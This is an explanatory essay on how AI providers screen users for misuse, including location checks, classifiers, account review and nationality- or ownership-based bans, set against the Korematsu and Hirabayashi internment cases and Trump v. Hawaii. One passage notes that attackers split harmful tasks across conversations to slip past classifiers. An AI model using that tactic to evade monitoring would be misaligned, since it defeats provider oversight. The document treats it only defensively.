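# Korematsu and AI misuse screening: banning or flagging users by nationality, ancestry or other group membership

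## How AI providers screen users for misuse

Misuse screening is how an AI provider, a company that offers an AI model to the public or to businesses, tries to find and stop users who seek harmful help or break its rules. Most checks concern what people do with the model. Others concern who or where people are, such as the country they connect from, the state that issued their passport, or the owner of the firm that pays the bill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run both kinds of checks. The hard cases arise when a check meant to stop misuse shuts people out because they belong to a group.

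Suppose a provider learns that hackers paid by a hostile state are using its model to look for weaknesses in power-grid software. It knows which state is involved but not which accounts. Tens of thousands of its other customers have some tie to that state, such as students abroad, exiles and people who work for a subsidiary of one of the state's companies. The provider can ban everyone with such a tie, which is quick and will stop some of the hackers, at least until they use someone else's identity. Or it can examine what each account has asked the model to do, which costs more, takes longer and will miss a hacker who hides the work well.

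In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, accepting the army's claim that it could not separate the disloyal from the loyal in time. A provider that bars a whole nationality because it cannot tell which users are misusing its service reasons similarly, except that a provider can examine what each user has done.

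### From the first connection to the ban

The first check is on location. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it supports its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, and treats all other places as unsupported. Customers who use the service from an unsupported place can lose their accounts. The check is blunt enough to affect customers from supported countries too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that they may have trouble logging in while they travel, and that the error can continue after they return home, in which case it advises clearing their browser's cookies. A payment method from an unsupported country also leads to a block.

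At sign-up, Anthropic texts a six-digit code to the new user's phone. It accepts only numbers from supported locations and refuses internet-based numbers. Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent spam and abuse, and internet-based numbers are cheap to get in bulk. But the check also enforces geographic limits, and it blocks people who have moved to a supported country but kept a phone number from an unsupported one.

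Once a user has access, providers rely mainly on classifiers, models that score how likely a request, conversation or account is to involve misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, gives the fullest public description. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety, places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes. When those patterns suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the output until a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

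*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where several Claude models run at once as classifiers, each checking for one type of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely.

A classifier of this sort can work without information about who is asking. It will also block some people who have done nothing wrong, because an attacker and a security engineer may type the same request. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation.

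An attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several conversations, so providers also review whole accounts. To watch for harmful cyber use, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose, for example, an automated influence operation in which no single post breaks a rule. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. Short of a ban, the company may watch the account more closely, switch it to stricter blocking, prompt the user to apply for vetted access, or withdraw the most advanced biology and cybersecurity functions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company has also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

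One account can serve many people, though. A tutoring company may send the questions of ten thousand pupils through one API account. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each end user, so that it can act against one who misbehaves without affecting the rest. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account. It can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, and members whose own accounts are in good standing then have to request a review. Screening by conduct can therefore still affect a whole group, though a small one.

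Identity verification is a newer form of screening. Anthropic may ask for identification when a user tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The user shows a physical, government-issued photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, to Persona, an outside firm that holds the images. According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI accepts only documents from supported countries. It gives no further details about a refusal and does not override results manually, but applicants who fail keep their existing access.

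A passport shows the provider a user's nationality, which no earlier layer could establish with any confidence. The provider can collect that fact without acting on it. Anthropic says its purpose is to confirm who the user is, which would require no rule about which passports are acceptable. OpenAI does have a rule about the issuing country, but it also accepts residence permits, which foreigners get from their country of residence rather than their country of citizenship.

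Providers run special access programmes for some users who need the help that classifiers block. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, has three tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for the middle tier, which covers attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to a test. They must provide evidence of their work, such as professional certifications, credit for a publicly catalogued software flaw or a redacted test report. The top tier covers tests on critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

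OpenAI's counterpart is called Daybreak. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks members for additional identification and details of their professional use. This is a fairly demanding form of individualised assessment, which means deciding about a person based on evidence of that person's own conduct or circumstances. Location still matters, however, because OpenAI says it is also taking further steps to restrict this access by high-risk entities and "in high-risk jurisdictions".

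The last layer of screening is the ban. Anthropic's Usage Policy allows it to warn a user or to throttle, limit, suspend or end their access when it merely suspects a violation. The policy also forbids banned users from returning through another account. Anthropic's examples of grounds for a ban are repeated violations of the Usage Policy, breach of the terms of service, use by someone under 18, and creation of the account from an unsupported location. Banned users can log in and appeal to the company's safeguards staff.

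### Four ways group membership can enter

Of those four grounds, location differs from repeated violations because it works as a group rule, one that restricts everyone in a class regardless of what each member has done. A user whose account came from an unsupported location can dispute the location, but good behaviour doesn't exempt them. If Anthropic suspects a user of writing malware, the user can explain that it was a classroom exercise.

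A provider can also use group membership as one input to a risk score for each account, for example by combining the country of the user's phone number with the volume and subject matter of their requests. If country carries little weight, it changes the outcome only for accounts whose conduct already looks suspicious. With enough weight, it keeps an account above the threshold however innocent the user's conduct, which has the same effect as a group rule. An outsider who sees only the list of inputs cannot tell how much weight country carries.

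A third route involves no decision about groups. A proxy is an observable trait, such as a time zone or a passport, that stands in for the fact that matters. Providers choose some proxies deliberately, but a classifier can pick up others in training. For example, a classifier trained on past bans, many of which happened to involve accounts active during Moscow office hours, may come to treat those hours as suspicious in themselves. It would then give a translator in Moscow, or in Istanbul, which keeps the same time, a worse score than a colleague in Lisbon. The provider may not notice until it compares results across groups, which requires knowing which users belong to which group.

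Finally, a provider can use group membership as a trigger for closer checking, such as a request for identification, a human review or a period of tighter monitoring. The outcome still depends on what the check finds, so this is the mildest of the four uses for innocent users, who lose some time and privacy but keep their accounts. However, as in policing, a provider that looks harder at one group will find more of that group's misuse even when every group misbehaves at the same rate, and its ban records will then appear to justify looking harder.

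A provider might combine these uses by barring new accounts from one country, asking existing customers with that country's passport for more documents, and running a classifier that has learned to treat the country's language as a warning sign. A user whose account was locked would have little means of knowing which measure was responsible.

### What "from a hostile state" can mean

The provider with the power-grid problem wanted to restrict people "from" a state, but "from" can refer to at least five different facts about a person. For example, an engineer whose grandparents were ethnic Chinese living in Vietnam might have been born in Ho Chi Minh City, moved to Canada as a child, and given up his Vietnamese citizenship to become Canadian. He might now live in Munich and work for a German firm wholly owned by a company in Shenzhen.

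His ancestry is Chinese and his national origin is Vietnamese. Both concern where a person's family comes from, so they coincide for most people, and he cannot change either. His nationality, meaning his legal citizenship, is Canadian, and his country of residence is Germany. Owners in China control his employer, but corporate control is a fact about the firm, not about him.

If the hostile state is China, each rule would affect him differently. A location block would let him use the model in Munich but not while visiting the parent company in China. A ban on Chinese nationals would not apply to him, though it would apply to a dissident who fled Beijing and still has only a Chinese passport. A ban based on Chinese ancestry would apply to him because of his grandparents. Anthropic does not list ancestry among its grounds for a ban, but a classifier that had learned to associate prompts in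 Chinese with misuse could still flag him if he used the model to help him write to his grandmother in Chinese.

The engineer would run into trouble because of who controls his employer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. His employer would lose access, and so would a Bavarian colleague with no other tie to China. The rule would not cover the engineer's private subscription. Anthropic based the change on the companies' legal duties, since their home governments can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever individual employees may prefer. This reasoning concerns governments' power over firms and does not assume that the engineer is disloyal, which is one reason to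 keep corporate control separate from nationality, and even more so from ancestry.

In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), the International Court of Justice held that "national origin" in the UN convention against racial discrimination does not include current nationality, because the convention is about characteristics that people have from birth. The ruling interprets a treaty between states and does not settle what a private company may do. Anthropic's rules forbid users to promote discrimination with Claude, and their list of protected attributes similarly includes national origin but, by design or not, omits nationality.

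### Terms for counting errors

Any of these checks will make mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of innocent users whom a check wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged users who are misusers. Precision depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of a population that has the trait sought, here the share of users who misuse a model. When the base rate is low, even a check with a low false positive rate can flag more innocent users than misusers.

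Outsiders know very little about these quantities. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals, and 42,000 bans overturned on appeal. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but this does not show what share of all bans were correct, because the great majority of banned users never appealed. Many of them may have been spammers who had large numbers of accounts and no interest in appealing, and others may have been innocent people who switched to a competitor. Anthropic also gives a single total for all grounds, so the figures do not show how many accounts it closed for misuse and how many because of the user's location.

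## Korematsu v. United States: exclusion without individual hearings

Fred Korematsu was a US citizen, born in the country to Japanese parents. In May 1942 he stayed in San Leandro, California, after the army had ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave. He had registered for the draft and had never been abroad, and the government did not claim that he was disloyal. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the army could enforce a rule against a whole group without first examining the people it covered.

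### From Executive Order 9066 to the Supreme Court

President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066 on 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. It allowed the Secretary of War and his commanders to exclude anyone they chose from designated military areas, to protect against spying and sabotage. The order did not mention ancestry, but a commission that Congress set up in 1980 to investigate the episode concluded that Roosevelt and his responsible cabinet officers knew the army would use it against people of Japanese descent. The finding is in a chapter of the commission's 1982 report, which the National Park Service has put online as *Executive Order 9066*.

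The power went to Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the army in the western states. In March, Congress made disobeying his orders a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. On 24 March he announced a curfew from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. It covered everyone of Japanese ancestry, including American citizens, but only foreign citizens among people of German and Italian descent. He also began to issue exclusion orders, one district at a time, starting with about fifty families on Bainbridge Island near Seattle.

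Exclusion Order No. 34, issued on 3 May, required people of Japanese ancestry to leave Korematsu's area by 9 May. An order from late March forbade them to leave the coastal zone on their own, so they had to report to the army, which sent them to guarded "assembly centers" and then, in most cases, to "relocation centers" inland. Korematsu did not report, and a federal court convicted him that September. The court suspended his sentence and put him on probation for five years, but the army took him into custody.

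The curfew had reached the Supreme Court before the removal did. Gordon Hirabayashi, a student at the University of Washington, deliberately broke the curfew, refused to report for removal and turned himself in to the FBI. An agent told him he would face no charges if he registered, but he declined as a matter of conscience. He received concurrent three-month sentences on the two counts. The justices upheld the curfew conviction, and because that was enough to sustain the sentence, they did not rule on the harder question of removal.

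In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), all nine justices voted to uphold the curfew. Chief Justice Harlan Stone called distinctions between citizens based solely on ancestry "odious to a free people", but he accepted this one as a wartime necessity. Justice William Douglas wrote separately that when the danger is great and time is short, temporarily treating people as a group may be the only practical course, whatever share of them turns out to deserve that treatment.

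Korematsu's case challenged the removal itself. The Court decided it by six votes to three on 18 December 1944.

### The majority's argument

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, began with a strict test. Legal restrictions on a single racial group are "immediately suspect", he wrote, and courts must give them "the most rigid scrutiny". He then argued roughly as follows:

1. In the spring of 1942 the military authorities feared an invasion of the West Coast, with spying and sabotage to help it.
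2. An "unascertained number" of the people of Japanese ancestry living there were disloyal, although most were loyal.
3. The army had found that it could not immediately separate the disloyal from the loyal, and the Court had no basis for rejecting that finding.
4. The danger was too urgent to wait until it could.
5. The army could therefore exclude the whole group for the time being.

Black's argument depends mostly on the third step, which he did not examine. He took it from *Hirabayashi*, where the Court had already declined to reject the judgement of the military and Congress. *Masquerading Behind a Facade of National Security* (2019), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, points out that this was close to the opposite of rigid scrutiny, since the army had to show only that the Court could not prove it wrong.

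The second step does not by itself justify singling out one group. Any large population contains an unascertained number of disloyal people, and there were certainly some among Americans of German and Italian descent. The argument also needs the premise that disloyalty was much more common or more dangerous in the excluded group than in others. In *Hirabayashi* the government had tried to support such a premise by citing Japanese Americans' culture, religion and education, but Black left it out. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, imagined Korematsu in San Leandro with a German enemy alien, an Italian enemy alien and a convicted traitor of American ancestry out on parole, a group in which only Korematsu would have been breaking the order.

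The Court in *Korematsu* had no statistical estimate of risk to consider, although people sometimes remember the decision as one about statistical risk. Black cited no estimate of how many Japanese Americans were disloyal in 1942, and he did not compare them with any other group. His one substantial figure came from later inquiries, which found that about 5,000 citizens of Japanese ancestry had refused to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States and renounce allegiance to the Japanese Emperor, and that several thousand evacuees had asked to go to Japan.

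The refusals cannot justify the earlier decision, because DeWitt did not have the figure when he issued his orders, and Black said he was upholding the exclusion as of the time it was made. The exclusion may also have caused some of the refusals. The government had already taken these people from their homes and confined them when officials asked the question, which could change a loyal person's answer. A citizen who had never felt any allegiance to the Emperor might also object to renouncing it, since that could imply he once had. Nor does refusing an oath show that a person would commit sabotage.

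Even taken at face value, the figure weakens the majority's argument. The exclusion covered about 70,000 citizens, so 5,000 refusals would be about 7%. (The rate among those asked was higher, because many of the 70,000 were children.) A rule that excludes everyone in a group has a precision equal to the group's base rate, so on these numbers the great majority of the citizens it removed would have been loyal. The government also got the figure by questioning people individually, which shows that loyalty could be investigated case by case, though it doesn't prove that the government could have done so in the spring of 1942.

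### What can be said for the majority

In early 1942 the United States was losing the war in the Pacific. Within three weeks of Pearl Harbor, Japan had taken Guam, Wake Island and Hong Kong and landed troops in the Philippines. On 27 February the Allies lost thirteen ships in the battle of the Java Sea. Many people believed local sympathisers had helped Germany conquer Norway, and expected Japan to try the same thing. Navy Secretary Frank Knox had wrongly told reporters that such a "fifth column" had been highly effective in Hawaii, and the government did not promptly correct him. Even Justice Frank Murphy, the exclusion's harshest critic on the Court, conceded that the fear of invasion was real and that commanders needed wide discretion.

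A commander in that position has good reason to worry more about the saboteur he misses than about the innocent people he inconveniences, and he can never be sure from intelligence that he has found every spy. Judges are badly placed to correct him because they see little of what he sees, they rule long afterwards, and some of his evidence may be too secret to show them. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who joined the majority, added that finding an order constitutional does not mean approving of it. He thought Congress and the President were responsible for judging whether the policy was wise.

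The justices also have a defence that the army does not, because they relied on the government's lawyers for an honest account of the facts and didn't get one.

Still, deference to commanders makes most sense for decisions that depend on military expertise, such as where an enemy might land or how many troops a harbour needs. Judging whether a particular grocer in San Leandro is loyal is not that kind of decision. Murphy argued that DeWitt's case rested largely on claims about race, religion and culture, on which a general has no special authority. The urgency was also fading. Korematsu argued that the danger of invasion had passed by May 1942, but Black rejected this in one sentence.

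### Could the government have judged people individually?

In his dissent, Justice Murphy attacked the claim that there had been no time for individual hearings. Nearly four months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, nearly eight before the last order, and almost eleven before the army had moved the last person. Meanwhile, the government had held investigations and hearings for people of German and Italian ancestry. Murphy found it incredible that the government could not hold hearings for 112,000 people, many of them children or elderly.

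In a footnote, Justice Murphy gave an example of individual hearings on a large scale. Shortly after the war began in Europe, Britain set up 112 tribunals, which examined about 74,000 German and Austrian aliens in six months. They exempted about 64,000 from internment and special restrictions and interned 2,000. Each person got a hearing, though at roughly 25 people per tribunal per week, the hearings must have been fairly brief. Britain did this for enemy aliens, whereas most of the people DeWitt removed were American citizens.

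The British tribunals did most of their work before Germany attacked western Europe. In the summer of 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, it interned thousands of people whom the tribunals had left free. The example therefore shows that a government can sort a population of this size in six months, but not that a frightened government will keep to the results.

In the United States, the FBI had drawn up lists of suspect aliens before the war, and within days of Pearl Harbor it had arrested 1,291 Japanese, 857 Germans and 147 Italians. By mid-February, just before Roosevelt signed the order, the Justice Department held 2,192 Japanese. The FBI arrested named people, but the criteria were often crude. The lists included Buddhist clergy and teachers of Japanese, whose occupations were treated as a sign of disloyalty. For citizens, Attorney General Francis Biddle insisted on the ordinary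 standard of probable cause to believe that the person had committed a crime.

Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer in Los Angeles, gave the best-known advice to judge people individually. He had studied Japanese in Tokyo and built a network of Japanese American informants. In his January 1942 report (Navy Department Library, *Ringle Report on Japanese Internment*), he argued that people had exaggerated the "Japanese problem", largely because of how Japanese Americans looked, and that the government should handle it "on the basis of the individual, regardless of citizenship". He thought at least three-quarters of the American-born were loyal, and that the most dangerous people were already in custody or belonged to organisations whose members the authorities mostly knew.

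Ringle estimated that potential saboteurs and agents made up less than 3% of the total, "or about 300" in the whole country, though this was one officer's judgement and not a measurement. The two figures don't match well, since 300 would be well under 1%. The commission's chapter gives his estimate as 3,500, which is much closer to 3%. Even if there were 3,500, excluding everyone would affect more than thirty other people for each potential agent.

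His report supports individual treatment less fully than its most quoted line suggests. He considered the Kibei especially dangerous. They were American citizens who had spent much of their youth in Japan and then returned. He wanted the authorities to regard them as enemy aliens despite their citizenship, and to detain many of them. That is also a group rule, although a far narrower one, and it relied on where someone had grown up as well as on ancestry. He also proposed letting other Japanese Americans do defence work, with more background checks than white Americans faced. In the terms used earlier for AI providers, ancestry would be a trigger for closer checking.

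None of the intelligence sources the commission reviewed, including Ringle, had recommended a mass exclusion. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, doubted how loyal American-born Japanese would be in an invasion, and two of his west coast offices strongly favoured removal. But he concluded that the demand for it came from political pressure, not facts. He and Ringle both knew that Japan had used white spies. A British intelligence officer in California thought Japan probably employed more white spies than Japanese ones, so removing everyone of Japanese ancestry would do nothing about the white ones.

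The navy chose not to challenge the army, according to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Kenneth Ringle*, and the army largely ignored his advice.

DeWitt's official report described the lack of any sabotage as a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would come. By that reasoning, both an attack and the absence of one were proof of danger, so nothing Japanese Americans did could count in their favour.

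### The two versions of DeWitt's report

Black's argument depends on the claim that the army lacked time to separate the loyal from the disloyal. If a few more months would have been enough, excluding everyone was at best a stopgap. But DeWitt believed that no amount of time would help, which is a claim about Japanese Americans themselves. The government nevertheless told the Supreme Court that the problem was a lack of time.

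In December 1941 he had resisted a proposal to detain the whole community, saying that "An American citizen, after all, is an American citizen", according to the history site What It Means to Be American. By January 1943 he told a fellow general that there was no such thing as a loyal Japanese and that no investigation could establish anyone's loyalty.

By then the army had asked him to prepare for about 30,000 loyalty investigations of people in the camps. He complained to John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, that this would be "an admission of an original mistake", because the army would not have removed these people if it could have determined their loyalty. McCloy disagreed. He thought the army had removed them because it expected an attack and could not immediately tell who was loyal.

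DeWitt gave his own view that April in the report explaining his orders. The judge who later reopened Hirabayashi's case described the report's history in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1986). In the first version, DeWitt wrote that it was impossible to tell the loyal from the disloyal with any safety. He wrote that the problem was "not that there was insufficient time" but that an exact separation was not feasible, and that the exclusion would have to last as long as the war.

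The report reached Washington a few weeks before the Supreme Court was due to hear Hirabayashi's appeal. McCloy objected to its sentence about time and its prediction that exclusion would last for the whole war, but he was content for it to say that time was of the essence. DeWitt at first refused to change a word, then gave way. The War Department proposed 55 changes. The new version dropped both points and added that the loyalties of Japanese Americans "were unknown, and time was of the essence". It still said that nobody could have made a positive determination, but a reader would now think the reason was a lack of time. Officers recalled the original copies, and one certified that he had watched the drafts and proofs burn.

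The Justice Department, which had to defend the orders, never received the original. In its *Hirabayashi* brief, it argued that the army had needed to deal with the entire group "at once". After oral argument, Solicitor General Charles Fahy told the Court in a memorandum that the government did not object to loyalty hearings in principle, but that they had been unavailable in the emergency. In *Korematsu*, Murphy quoted the line about time being of the essence to attack it, without knowing that the War Department had inserted it.

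The change mattered legally because a court might reasonably defer to the army on the military question of how much time it had, but courts routinely decide factual questions such as whether anyone can tell a loyal person from a disloyal one. Judge Donald Voorhees believed the justices would not have had to defer if they had seen the original. Hirabayashi's lawyers could have pointed out that the government could clear tens of thousands of people with little effort, starting with infants, schoolchildren and the infirm.

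The same distinction applies to AI providers. If a provider bars a group because it cannot yet tell which members are misusing its model, outsiders can ask how long it needs and what it is doing in the meantime. More time and better tools will not change the ban if the provider thinks no record of a person's conduct could ever clear them.

### The convictions reopened

In late 1982 Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for the federal commission, happened to notice a copy of the original report on an archivist's desk at the National Archives and saw that its wording differed from the published text. Early the next year Korematsu, Hirabayashi and Minoru Yasui, who had also challenged the curfew, asked federal courts for writs of *coram nobis*. This rare remedy allows a court to correct a fundamental error of fact in a conviction after the person has served the sentence.

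Korematsu's case was decided first, largely on the basis of a different concealment. DeWitt's report claimed that Japanese Americans had been signalling to enemy ships and using illegal radio transmitters, which the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had found to be untrue. In 1944, Justice Department lawyers drafting the government's brief added a footnote warning the Supreme Court that the report conflicted with information the department held. Fahy softened this to a conflict with the department's "views", and the final version mentioned no conflict. Two of the lawyers, Edward Ennis and John Burling, had protested in writing that the report contained deliberate falsehoods. At the hearing, Fahy told the justices that no one in a responsible position had ever taken a contrary view. *Masquerading Behind a Facade of National Security* recounts that the Acting Solicitor General,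 Neal Katyal, acknowledged in 2011 that his predecessor had misled the Court.

By the 1980s the government no longer wanted to defend Korematsu's conviction, but it asked the court to dismiss the case without making any findings. Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused. In *Korematsu v. U.S.* (1984), she vacated the conviction because the government had knowingly withheld information on the central question of military necessity. She wrote that nobody could know whether the full facts would have changed the outcome in 1944. She could correct errors of fact but not of law, so the Supreme Court's decision remained a precedent, whatever weight it still carried.

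She also drew on the unanimous findings of the commission, which had held about twenty days of hearings and heard from more than 720 witnesses. The commission had concluded that military necessity did not justify the exclusion, and blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

Voorhees went further than Patel on one point, finding that the original report probably would have changed the result on Hirabayashi's refusal to report for removal. He vacated that conviction but let the curfew conviction stand, because the curfew had been a relatively mild and short-lived burden. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Hirabayashi v. US* (1987), holding that both convictions had the same legal foundation, and vacated both. By this stage the government accepted that DeWitt had acted on racist views and had made no military judgement about time, but it argued that the justices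 should have worked this out in 1943 from the evidence they had, and would probably have ruled the same way regardless. The Ninth Circuit did not accept that the government could blame a court it had misled.

### Endo, and Jackson's warning about precedent

The Supreme Court decided *Ex parte Endo* on the same day it upheld Korematsu's conviction. The government conceded that Mitsuye Endo, a US citizen held in a relocation center, was loyal, and the Court held that the government could not keep detaining her. The Court reasoned that the President and Congress had not authorized her continued detention, and it did not decide whether the Constitution forbade it.

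The two decisions are hard to reconcile from Korematsu's point of view, since nobody had questioned his loyalty either. Black answered that excluding people from an area and detaining them are different acts, and that Korematsu's conviction concerned only the first. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, thought this distinction was a fiction. Korematsu could not legally stay and could legally leave only by way of a guarded camp, so in Roberts's view the orders were parts of a single plan to lock people up. Roberts might have accepted a real temporary exclusion, like clearing a street during a fire. Black replied that the later order had superseded the ban on leaving.

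*Endo* fits the majority's reasoning in one respect. The government's excuse for treating everyone alike was that it could not tell who was loyal, and that excuse no longer applied to Endo once the government conceded that she was. The same reasoning would limit an AI provider that barred a nationality because it lacked information about individual users and later obtained that information.

In his dissent, Jackson said he could not tell whether the exclusion was militarily reasonable, because no court had taken evidence on the subject and the justices had only DeWitt's own unsworn account. He thought this would usually be so with military orders. He therefore rejected Murphy's approach of reviewing them for reasonableness, but he also did not want courts to enforce them against citizens in violation of the Constitution.

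Jackson feared the ruling more than the order. A military order lasts no longer than the emergency, and the next commander can revoke it. But once a court finds the order constitutional, the principle remains available "like a loaded weapon" to any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. As evidence, Jackson noted that the Court had stressed in *Hirabayashi* that it was ruling only on a curfew, yet eighteen months later Black cited that decision in upholding the removal of people from their homes.

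The weakness of Jackson's position is that it would have left the army free to carry out the removals by force, as long as it did not ask a civilian court to help. He admitted this, and said that the main restraint on those who command the military had to be political and moral. His warning about precedent has held up better, since the Supreme Court did not repudiate *Korematsu* until 2018.

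## What later Supreme Court rulings left of Korematsu

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court repudiated its 1944 *Korematsu* decision in the same opinion that upheld another group rule. Five of the nine justices let stand President Donald Trump's restrictions on entry to the United States by nationals of several countries, most of them predominantly Muslim. Lawyers have argued ever since about how much of *Korematsu* the Court rejected. No court would now cite it to approve the removal of citizens by race, but courts might still defer to the government's security claims as *Korematsu* did, and the earlier ruling on the curfew may still stand.

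### The entry ban

Trump's proclamation of September 2017 was his third attempt at a travel ban. By the time the justices ruled, it covered Iran, Libya, North Korea, Somalia, Syria, Yemen and some Venezuelan officials and their families. The terms varied by country. Iranian students could still come, for example, but Syrian students could not. Permanent residents were exempt, and officials could grant waivers case by case. The government said it had reviewed the information every country shares with the United States about its citizens, such as criminal records, and that the listed countries shared too little for officials to vet applicants or posed other risks.

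The challengers, including the state of Hawaii, argued that the real reason was religion. As a candidate, Trump had called for a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States".

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, applied rational basis review, the most lenient test in US constitutional law, because decisions about which foreigners to admit belong mainly to Congress and the President. He was willing to consider Trump's statements, but he would uphold the ban as long as someone could reasonably see a purpose in it other than hostility to Muslims. He easily found one, because the text did not mention religion, the listed countries held only about 8% of the world's Muslims, and several agencies had taken part in the review. The government therefore did not have to prove, as strict scrutiny would have required, that shutting out almost every Syrian was a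 narrowly tailored answer to a gap in Syrian records, only that a sensible official might have thought it addressed that gap.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. Hawaii*, which Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined, described "stark parallels" with *Korematsu*. She argued that in both cases the government invoked a vague threat to justify a sweeping exclusion and would not reveal what its own agencies thought of the danger, and that the Court deferred despite strong evidence of hostility to the group. Neal Katyal, the former Acting Solicitor General who argued the challengers' side, later wrote in an essay that readers of the majority opinion would learn little about the ban's history and would have to turn to the dissent for it, as in 1944. The justices of 2018 also lacked one excuse that the earlier ones had, because Trump had made his remarks in public.

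Roberts replied that *Korematsu* had "nothing to do with this case", but because the dissent had raised it, he also called it "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

### Removing citizens and refusing entry to foreigners

Roberts contrasted the forced relocation of US citizens "solely and explicitly on the basis of race" with a "facially neutral policy denying certain foreign nationals the privilege of admission". This contrast draws several distinctions, some much better than others.

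The best argument for distinguishing visa refusals from Korematsu concerns what people lose. Refusing a visa can separate a family for years, but it doesn't confine anyone to a camp. Every country also chooses which foreigners to admit, and it normally expects applicants to show that they qualify. Fred Korematsu had no such burden, because he was an American citizen already living in San Leandro.

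Facial neutrality is a weaker ground, since Executive Order 9066 was neutral on its face too.

The distinction between citizens and foreigners also fits the 1942 removals less well than Roberts implied. More than a third of the people the army removed were not US citizens. Most of these were Japanese nationals, and many had lived in the United States for decades, but the law barred Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens because of their race. A wartime order against "Japanese nationals" would have seemed to be based on citizenship, but it would have applied to people whom Congress had excluded from citizenship on racial grounds. Roberts's sentence condemns only the relocation of citizens, though he surely did not mean to approve the removal of these noncitizens.

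The 2017 ban also judged individuals by their group. The government argued that it could not get the information to tell a dangerous Syrian from a harmless one, so it would admit almost none. Black had accepted a similar argument about Japanese Americans. The argument is more plausible for the ban, because foreign governments, some of them hostile or barely functioning, held the missing records, while the people DeWitt removed had American neighbours, employers and school reports. However, consular officers interview visa applicants one at a time, and the waivers imply that the government thought it could clear some of them. Justice Stephen Breyer, who also dissented, doubted that it was making much effort to do so. He noted that officials had approved two waivers in the first month, when 6,555 applicants were eligible.

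### What the Court overruled

Greene (2019), in *Is Korematsu Good Law?*, called the overruling "empty". He argued that *Korematsu* contains many propositions, and that overruling it means little unless the Court specifies which of them it is disavowing. He also pointed out that the passage was dicta, meaning that the Court did not need it to decide the case, so it does not strictly bind lower courts. Fred Korematsu's daughter, Karen Korematsu (2018), complained the day after the ruling that the Court had rejected the incarceration without rejecting the rationale behind it. *Masquerading Behind a Facade of National Security* similarly concludes that the majority repudiated mass racial incarceration but repeated *Korematsu*'s extreme deference.

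The point about dicta is now much weaker. In 2023, when the Court struck down the use of race in university admissions, the majority wrote that it had overruled *Korematsu*, and a lower court would be foolish to treat the case's status as unsettled. Greene's main objection still stands, because neither opinion states how closely judges must check a claim that the government cannot sort people individually. Black's call in *Korematsu* for "the most rigid scrutiny" also survives, having developed into the strict scrutiny that courts now apply to racial classifications.

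### The curfew ruling that nobody overruled

Eric Muller, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, thinks the celebrations and the complaints both missed the more dangerous precedent, the curfew decision in *Hirabayashi*. In *Korematsu, Hirabayashi, and the Second Monster*, he points out that the Court has never overruled it and that judges and lawyers still cite it without embarrassment. Nobody is likely to propose removing a whole race from a coast again. A curfew is milder and therefore "arguably more repeatable", as Muller wrote in *The Supreme Court was right to overturn Korematsu* (2018).

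He is right about the precedent's formal status. Roberts condemned forcible relocation to camps, which does not describe a curfew, and the 1987 ruling that cleared Hirabayashi left the precedent in place. But a government would probably struggle to use the 1943 decision today. A curfew by ancestry would face modern strict scrutiny, which puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas the justices in 1943 asked for little more than a reasonable basis. The greater risk is probably that a judge borrows the reasoning to uphold something less blatant, such as extra checks at an airport.

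Hu (2020), in *Digital Internment*, replied to Muller that whether the two precedents still have force depends on what the entry ban did, and that the Court had failed to examine the programme behind it, which the administration called "Extreme Vetting". Hu describes the programme as a "digital internment" that combines cybersurveillance with administrative restraints. The phrase is a stretch, since officials can investigate travellers online without detaining them. But Hu identifies something that Muller leaves out. A system that vets every person separately can still burden a group as a whole if people are vetted because they belong to that group.

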